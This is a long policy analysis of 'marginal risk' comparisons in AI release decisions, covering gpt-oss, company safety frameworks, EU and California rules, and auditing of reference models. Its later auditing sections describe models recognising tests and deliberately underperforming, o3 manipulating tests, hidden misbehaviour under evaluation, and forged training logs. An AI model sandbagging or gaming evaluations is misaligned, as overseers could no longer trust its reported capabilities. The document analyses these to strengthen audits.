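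Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the assessment for relying on a moving target, using internal frameworks and lacking external oversight. The first two criticisms are fair. The third needs qualifying, because METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received. But the reviewers advised on how to test the model, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release it.

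### What test scores leave out

Two models with equal scores can add different amounts of risk if one is easier to obtain or use. Wallace and colleagues tested a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to estimate the most an attacker could get from o3 by bypassing its safeguards. But attackers who use o3 through OpenAI's service have to bypass those safeguards and risk losing access, whereas anyone can run gpt-oss privately. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the harm from attackers who could act only because a public release made it easy.

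Ease of use matters among open-weight models too. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a successor to Kimi K2, had 10% as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, which implies that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. Most of those users were presumably harmless, but a comparison of scores doesn't account for how many people a model reaches. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only scores and that other factors, such as ease of fine-tuning, could also matter.

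Judged by the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues, OpenAI's assessment is strong on the threat, the comparison with existing models and the uncertainties. Apart from a call for more investment in defences, it contains little about existing ones or how easily new ones could deal with the added risk. A small gain in test scores might matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how strong the defences are.

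The gpt-oss release shows that a developer can run a detailed relative test before publishing a model's weights, and can publish enough about the test for outsiders to find its weak points. The release is weak evidence that such tests prevent harm. OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, chose the references and interpreted the results, and the model passed. One release cannot show whether the same process would have stopped a more dangerous model. An absence of known attacks using gpt-oss would not prove the assessment right either, since such attacks are rare with or without the model.

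### Open-weight releases in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a similar standard for Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model it released in July 2026. It asked whether the release would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open-weight models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

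Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use. But its evidence is much harder to check than OpenAI's, because the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for hazardous biology or cybersecurity and doesn't name the open-weight models used as the reference for those tests.

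The card does name competing models for general tests. On PhD-level science questions, for example, Inkling scored 87.2% and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 91.1%. Inkling's lower score makes the company's conclusion plausible, although a model can be ordinary at general science and unusually good at one hazardous task. As with gpt-oss, readers have no figure for how much added risk would have counted as "material".

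Outsiders published the numbers for Kimi K3, another open-weight model from 2026. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, tested the model on a simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| The most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 |

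Kimi K3 would easily meet a cap set at the level of the leading US models. It would break a cap set at the level of existing open-weight models unless the allowance was at least six steps. NIST published both comparisons, which show that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models but considerably ahead of the models people could already download.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes combining relative and absolute limits. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, which has a commercial interest in the rules for open-weight releases. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may release a green model's weights in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. A model enters the red zone by crossing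 fixed thresholds for dangers such as biological threats, regardless of what competing models can do.

The framework gives Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives a developer time to repeat a comparison before the release becomes irreversible.

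The relative part of the framework determines how much scrutiny a model needs. Models that exceed the best closed models get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, those level with them get standardised tests, and those well below need only lighter measures. This saves effort on weak models, but attackers may not have free use of the closed models that serve as the reference. Kimi K3 might qualify for lighter measures because it was 11.5 steps behind the best closed models, even though it was six steps ahead of anything attackers could download. Lighter testing would also make it easier to miss a model crossing one of the fixed lines.

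## Which baselines company frameworks and regulators name

OpenAI and Thinking Machines chose for themselves which models to compare their open-weight releases with. A developer has less room to pick a convenient reference if it publishes its choice in advance. Many developers now do this in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers they test for, the level of ability at which each danger becomes serious, and what they will do when a model reaches that level.

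A model that exceeds the reference can usually still be released, but only with safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. A company can therefore use different references to judge a model's danger and to set its safeguards. Several companies judge danger against a world without today's AI, then look at rivals' models when deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* with the 2025 frameworks of Microsoft and Amazon.

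| Company | Version and date | Reference for judging danger | Role of other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Tools of 2021 (biology and chemistry); OpenAI's own research in 2024 (AI research) | Can lower the safeguards required |
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 (novel weapons); past pace of AI progress (AI research) | Can help justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high |
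| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | A world without generative AI (misuse); historical pace of AI progress (AI research) | Can lower the safeguards and security required |
| Meta | 2, 7 April 2026 | What is possible without general-purpose AI | Available to the control group in uplift trials |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Other available tools and information | Open-weight models are part of the reference |
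| Amazon | February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools | Not named, but may count as existing tools |

The companies are much vaguer about how far a model may exceed the reference. In biology, OpenAI looks for "meaningful" assistance, Anthropic for models that "significantly" help, and Amazon for "material" uplift. Two teams could read the same trial result and disagree about whether it meets any of these standards.

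The reference is often undated. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that most published frameworks contain slight variations on one biological threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, "compared to other available resources". Those resources grow every year, so unless a company fixes a date for the comparison, a model can give more help each year without reaching the threshold.

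### OpenAI's fixed dates and its clause about rivals

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This baseline stays fixed even if a rival releases a stronger model, so in practice it works much like an absolute cap.

Fixing the baseline at a past date has two drawbacks. Researchers who want a control group with the tools of 2021 must keep AI out of the group's search results, which gets harder over time. And once a model has clearly passed the threshold, the threshold no longer separates it from a far more dangerous model. OpenAI has a higher level, Critical, to make that distinction, but names no baseline for it in biology. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can run the whole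 process of making a threat without human intervention.

OpenAI measures how much AI speeds up AI research against a 2024 baseline. A model reaches High if its effect, relative to that baseline, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and sustain that pace for several months. A fixed baseline captures gains that accumulate over several years. If AI made researchers 50% more productive every year, they would be about five times as productive after four years, but a comparison with the previous year would show only a 50% gain each time.

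OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework keeps the 2021 baseline, which marks the middle of three levels of biological and chemical risk. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The same Preparedness Framework lets rivals back in when OpenAI sets its safeguards. Another developer might release a model at High or Critical without comparable protections. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

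- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is easiest to meet when the rival has no safeguards at all, because almost any filter is more protective than none. In that case the first condition is the main constraint, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it. The public acknowledgement is more useful to outsiders, who at least learn from it that OpenAI has relaxed a standard.

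These conditions apply when OpenAI changes its requirements. But its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's release could influence that decision without a formal change to the requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal such an influence.

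Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but it allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, not remove them. OpenAI also promises to halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### How Anthropic's exception became a procedure

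Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to rivals only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Williams and colleagues quote the policy's example of a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI itself could help with defence.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic argued that the added risk would be small and said it would push for US regulation to bring the total risk down to an acceptable level.

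That clause was still in force in May 2025. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Someone who read only the opening would not have learned that the commitment partly depended on other companies.

Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, a comprehensive rewrite. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

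Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers.

Further duties apply if Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is high but relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then:

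1. compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors;
2. explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
3. set out any benefits of keeping its models available or developing stronger ones;
4. describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the company's directors, must explicitly approve it too.

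Of the procedures described here, Anthropic's restricts relative arguments the most. But it sets no level of absolute risk at which the company must stop regardless of what its rivals do. It also doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major or supporting role, and the extra approval depends on that decision.

Anthropic has also made two promises that raise its standards based on comparisons with rivals. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise doesn't apply if a competitor is close. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay its own work until it does. This second promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors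 can't make a strong safety argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to doing so.

### Anthropic's two reference points

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. It gives no baseline date for its lower threshold, which concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training.

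A 2023 baseline is more permissive than OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools because it includes early chatbots. The difference may be small, since neither of the two trials from early 2024 found a clear benefit from such models.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in pace and the automation of research is a plausible main cause. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect and the fastest extended pace it has seen without significant help from AI.

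In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count under this test if AI greatly sped up research while other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

Its example of a normal year is a ninefold increase in effective scale, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If progress without AI's help slowed to threefold a year and AI brought it back up to ninefold, the pace would be double what it would have been without AI, since 3 × 3 = 9. But it would be no faster than in the past, so the model wouldn't cross the threshold by this route.

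Anthropic compares progress with the historical pace because it wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace suggests that the trend will continue without accelerating. This is a fair reason, but under this comparison AI could take over a large share of research without meeting the threshold, as long as the overall pace holds steady. Anthropic's promises about competitors would not apply in that case either, because they use the same threshold to define "highly capable" models.

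### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024. Williams and colleagues recount that this version didn't mention competitors' models. The second version, in February 2025, made adopting its protocols partly dependent on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower clause about security.

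Google DeepMind measures the added harm from misuse "relative to a baseline without generative AI", according to a footnote in the current version of its framework, 3.1. It considers other companies' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind thinks its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker protection against theft of a model's weights if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security.

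Comparing a new model with rivals' models can lead Google DeepMind to accept weaker safeguards than the pre-AI baseline alone would suggest. Suppose 2% of novices succeed at a hazardous task without generative AI, 10% succeed with a rival's poorly protected model and 11% succeed with a new Google model. The new model raises the success rate nine percentage points above the pre-AI baseline, which might well count as dangerous. But it adds only one point to what the rival's model already provides, so Google DeepMind could decide that modest safeguards are enough. Because of the pre-AI baseline, the company must still recognise the model as dangerous and assess its safeguards before release, though this doesn't guarantee that those safeguards will be strong.

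Google DeepMind attaches none of OpenAI's three conditions to this comparison, but it does limit where the comparison applies. For models that could accelerate AI research, it does not list other companies' models as a factor in judging safeguards on use, although they can still affect the level of security.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had the most permissive wording. It set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a specific path to catastrophe. According to Williams and colleagues, a model reached the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two models were equally dangerous, neither would reach the critical level, because the scenario could still occur with the other.

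In April 2026 Meta made "substantially contribute" its main standard and defined it as being a material factor in the outcome. A dangerous model can meet that standard even if another one is already public. "Uniquely enable" remains one of two ways to reach the critical level.

Meta loosened the consequences of crossing a threshold at the same time. In the first version, the response was "Stop" for a critical-risk model and "Do not release" for a high-risk one. These became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". More models should now cross the thresholds, but crossing one no longer stops a project if Meta can show that safeguards reduce the risk enough.

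Meta also uses two baselines that can give different answers. Its framework includes a catastrophe only if nobody could currently cause it, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools but without general-purpose AI, which is a pre-AI baseline. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", which is a post-AI baseline. With the figures from the Google example, a study whose control group used the rival's model would find an uplift of one point, not nine. Meta could resolve the conflict by adding a control group without AI.

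In its 2025 framework, Microsoft considers a model's uplift relative to other tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models" (quoted by Williams and colleagues), so each stronger open-weight release raises the baseline. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft still tracks whether a model gives "significant capability uplift" to someone seeking weapons of mass destruction. Amazon looks for uplift beyond publicly available research and existing tools, which may or may not include other AI models.

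Including rivals' models in the baseline for judging whether a model is dangerous is more permissive than considering them after that judgment. If they are in the baseline, a model that adds little to what rivals offer never counts as dangerous, so the company has no reason to explain why its safeguards are weak.

### How common the practice is, and the companies' reasons

Williams and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The other seven were Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab.

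The six clauses differ greatly in strength. OpenAI stated conditions for weakening its safeguards, while Amazon had only a phrase that might cover other models. The count therefore shows that the idea is common among large developers, but not that the six companies have agreed on a rule or that any of them has used a rival's model to justify weaker safeguards.

Williams and colleagues found that only Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly justified the practice in their frameworks. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model raises overall risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Anthropic now describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses to build protections while others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this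 situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Google DeepMind makes the related argument in its framework that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This is most convincing for security, because guarding a model's weights at great expense achieves little if a would-be thief can download an equally capable model for free.

This argument is much less convincing for harms that grow with the number of users. Williams and colleagues give the example of chatbots that worsen people's mental health. If one company's chatbot does this, a second company that drops its own protections exposes its users as well, and the total harm rises. Williams and colleagues also point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

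They do find a partial precedent in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory relatively low. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation, which AI developers mostly lack.

Cost is probably a reason too, although it doesn't appear in any of the frameworks. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that builds them may fall behind if its competitors don't. Williams and colleagues note that strong safeguards can also help a company by attracting customers and staff or preparing it for later regulation. They are mainly concerned that comparing risk with competitors could raise the total risk and erode safety standards.

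### What the law compares a model with

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with systemic risk, chiefly those with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer whose model matches its most advanced rivals therefore faces extra obligations, whereas under several company frameworks matching rivals could justify weaker safeguards.

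On its own, this definition would stop covering older models as the best models improved. A model that matched the best in 2025 might be far behind by 2028 without becoming any safer. The Act limits this effect with an absolute test. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, though the European Commission can change that figure.

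Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to show that they meet these obligations. One of its provisions is close to a relative cap. It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks, which draws mainly on the Code, has a separate section on this provision.

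The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
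3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
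3. No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring afterwards. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer must find another one or carry out the steps it skipped.

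Unlike the company clauses, this provision requires the reference model's risks to be acceptable. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards when a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, but such a model could not serve as the reference under the Code. The requirement to know the reference well also favours a developer's own earlier models over a rival's. However, the cap is only as reliable as the benchmarks. A model can match its predecessor on short tests and still be better at long practical tasks, so the condition about other known differences is important.

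The Code is more lenient about security. A developer is exempt from the commitment to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A single open-weight release can therefore remove this duty for many weaker models. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may also use competitors' models to justify weaker protections against misuse and accidents.

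California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a baseline that excludes modern AI. The Act concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. It excludes the risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained model that underlies modern AI systems. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a competitor's chatbot.

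## How a reference model and the comparison with it can be audited

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can skip the outside evaluation otherwise required before release if the developer itself judges a new model no riskier than a safe reference model. To check that judgment, or compliance with any other relative cap, an auditor would have to establish that the reference model is as limited as the developer says, that the developer tested both models equally hard, and that any difference between them is small enough.

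### Checking the reference model's training data

The most direct evidence is the training data. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training computation for filtering, so an auditor with a copy of the data could run a different filter over it to see what the original missed. Reading a random sample reveals much less. If 3,000 random documents contain nothing hazardous, the true share could still be about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Among the 410 million web pages they filtered, that would be 410,000 hazardous pages. To rule out more than 2,000 hazardous pages, the auditor would have to read about 615,000 pages and find nothing hazardous.

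The auditor also needs to know that the model came from this data and nothing else. Under a scheme called proof of learning, the developer logs the training settings, saved copies of the weights, and the examples used between one copy and the next. The auditor repeats some of the steps and checks that they lead to the next saved copy, allowing a small error for differences between chips.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains how a developer could forge such a log. Each training step averages the changes computed from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. In a toy model with one weight, two examples that would change the weight by 2 and 4 average 3, as do two that would change it by 1 and 5. A developer who trained on a forbidden example can therefore look for a batch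 without it that gives nearly the same step, and log that batch instead. Thudi and colleagues did this with standard models and datasets.

Since training with or without the forbidden example can produce the same weights, the final weights can't prove that a developer unlearned it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular procedure. They suggest using verifiable computation, a set of techniques for proving that a computer ran a given program correctly. Handing over the training log while training is still under way might also help, because the developer would have less time to search for substitutes for the forbidden example.

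Forging is a bigger problem for privacy than for safety. If harmless documents could have produced exactly the same weights, the model is equally dangerous whichever documents it was trained on, and an auditor can test its knowledge. But tests can miss knowledge. The main reason to trust a filtered reference model is its training history, and a forged history would remove that reason.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions of unlearning that use a retrained model are generally not auditable, because the retrained model is unknown. It instead proposes a condition of statistical independence, which an auditor can check without retraining.

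### Testing for traces of particular texts

An auditor without the training data can still test whether a model has seen certain texts, a technique called membership inference. MUSE's privacy leakage score is one example. The technique can also refute a developer's stated ε. If an unlearned model is within ε = 1 of a retrained one, nobody can tell which is which more than e/(1 + e), or 73%, of the time. An auditor who gets it right 90% of the time for both models has shown that

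ε ≥ ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2,

so the claim is false.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) apply this idea to many pieces of data at once in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. In each run, they add a random half of a set of candidate batches to the training data, train a model, unlearn the added batches, and guess from the result which ones they had added. More accurate guesses give a higher lower limit on ε. The limits were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, consistent with those guarantees, but often above 50 or 60 for methods without one. An ε of 50 permits a factor of about 5 × 10^21, which provides no protection.

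This audit can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one, because a better guessing method might succeed where this one failed. It also requires training and unlearning many times, which is feasible for the small image and Shakespeare datasets that Sarmasarkar and colleagues used but not for a leading language model. They cite evidence that dishonest companies can get around an older check, in which users plant a hidden pattern in their data and see whether the model still reacts to it after deletion.

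Membership inference detects whether a model was trained on particular texts, but a reference model can learn the same facts from other documents. The auditor therefore also has to test what the reference model knows about the subject and how quickly it learns more.

### Testing both models equally hard

A test score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Suppose a cap allows a new model to score up to 5 percentage points above the reference model. Thorough testing would give the reference model 50% and the new model 58%, and hasty testing would lower either score by 10 points.

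| Testing of the reference | Testing of the new model | Measured gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough (50%) | Thorough (58%) | 8 points | fails |
| Thorough (50%) | Hasty (48%) | −2 points | passes |
| Hasty (40%) | Thorough (58%) | 18 points | fails |
| Hasty (40%) | Hasty (48%) | 8 points | fails |

The error in the second row benefits a developer that wants to release the new model. The error in the third row is more cautious, because it makes the new model look more capable relative to the reference model than it is. OpenAI made this kind of error with gpt-oss when it gave the rival models less training and fewer tools.

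Even without bad intent, time pressure can produce the more dangerous error, which is underestimating how far a model exceeds the reference. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 than it had for the earlier o1, and that METR expected higher scores with more effort. Anyone who compared METR's results for the two models might have underestimated how much better o3 was.

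The comparison also depends on the software around each model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a remark by Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Using the same software for both models isn't necessarily fair, because a developer may have refined that software for its own model. A fairer rule would allow each model the same expert time, computation and number of attempts, and let the testers adapt their methods to each.

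Both models should also be tested in the same state, with safeguards or without. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most companies reported results for only one of these states. On WMDP's chemistry questions, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would look similar under a cap on knowledge but very different under a cap on outputs. Comparing one model's knowledge with another's filtered answers would not measure the difference in either knowledge or outputs.

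### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists this among the reasons why testing a finished model just before release isn't enough. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

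The problem also came up when METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low, but worried that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

This evidence concerns misbehaviour, and doesn't show that models deliberately fail biology exams. If one did, it could easily appear to meet a cap. Suppose a new model can score 60%, the reference scores 50%, and the cap allows the new model 5 points more than the reference, or 55%. If the new model recognises 30% of the questions as a test of dangerous knowledge and answers them all wrong, it scores 42% and passes. If the reference did the same, it would score 35%, the limit would drop to 40%, and the new model would still fail. The comparison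 is therefore least reliable when a new model recognises tests and an older reference doesn't.

If a reference model cheats on a test, its score rises and the cap becomes looser. TechCrunch reports that METR noticed o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

Auditors have some ways to catch a model that deliberately underperforms. They can read its unedited reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. They can train both models briefly on correct answers to other questions, since a model that was holding back may improve faster than it could have learned the subject. They can also compare its biology score with its general ability. A very low biology score could mean that the developer filtered the training data well or that the model is holding back, and records of the training data can help auditors tell which.

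### Showing that a difference is small enough

As with uplift trials, the upper confidence limit on the true difference must fall within the allowance, and finding no significant difference isn't enough. If the new model scores 54% on 100 questions and the reference 50%, the difference isn't significant, but its upper 95% confidence limit is about 16 points, far above an allowance of 5.

With 4,000 questions per model, scores of 53% and 50% would differ significantly, but the upper limit on the difference would be about 4.8 points, so the new model would pass. A model can therefore be measurably better than the reference and still meet the cap.

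A cap needs a one-sided version of what statisticians call an equivalence test. It starts from the assumption that the new model exceeds the allowance, and the developer has to supply enough evidence to reject that assumption. For two models with true scores of p₁ and p₂, the number of questions each must answer is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d².

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model that is exactly at the allowance to 5%. The 0.842 gives a model that deserves to pass an 80% chance of passing. The distance d is the allowance minus the new model's true lead. With both models at 50% and an allowance of 5 points, this gives

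n = 6.18 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,240.

The number grows quickly as the allowance shrinks or the new model gets closer to it.

| Allowance | New model's true lead | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 310 |
| 5 points | 0 | 1,240 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 3,430 |
| 2 points | 0 | 7,730 |
| 1 point | 0 | 30,900 |

WMDP's 1,273 biology questions are just enough for an allowance of 5 points. The virology test that SecureBio used on gpt-oss had 101 questions, so by this formula the smallest allowance it could support is about 17 points.

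The formula treats the two models' answers as independent. If both models answer the same questions, the auditor can compare them question by question and needs fewer questions. For example, if exactly one model is right on 20% of the questions, about 500 questions are enough for a 5-point allowance.

Requiring a model to pass several tests increases the number of questions each test needs. If a model no better than the reference has an 80% chance of passing each of ten tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten, assuming the results are independent. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,700 questions per test. Averaging the tests instead, as developers will be tempted to do, can hide a large lead over the reference on the test of the most dangerous knowledge.

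Adding test questions also doesn't remove the effect of chance in training. If two models trained in the same way can differ by 3 points, a 3-point gap between the capped model and the reference model might be due to chance, and the developer would have to train several reference models to find out.

### What outside auditors can see

Most of these checks require a company's cooperation. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun giving METR staff "employee-like access" and lets them publish their conclusions.

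EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than in the past, which is a relative measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own threshold for AI research involves a doubling of pace. METR's range includes a doubling but also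 smaller increases, and the threshold may measure progress differently.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One of METR's two explanations is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Weak testing of the reference would have made the recent improvement look larger than it was, as in the third row of the elicitation table.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to reveal that the redactions had happened, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

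*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But deep access has produced unwelcome findings. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

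OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the tasks of the four organisations involved.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
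| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

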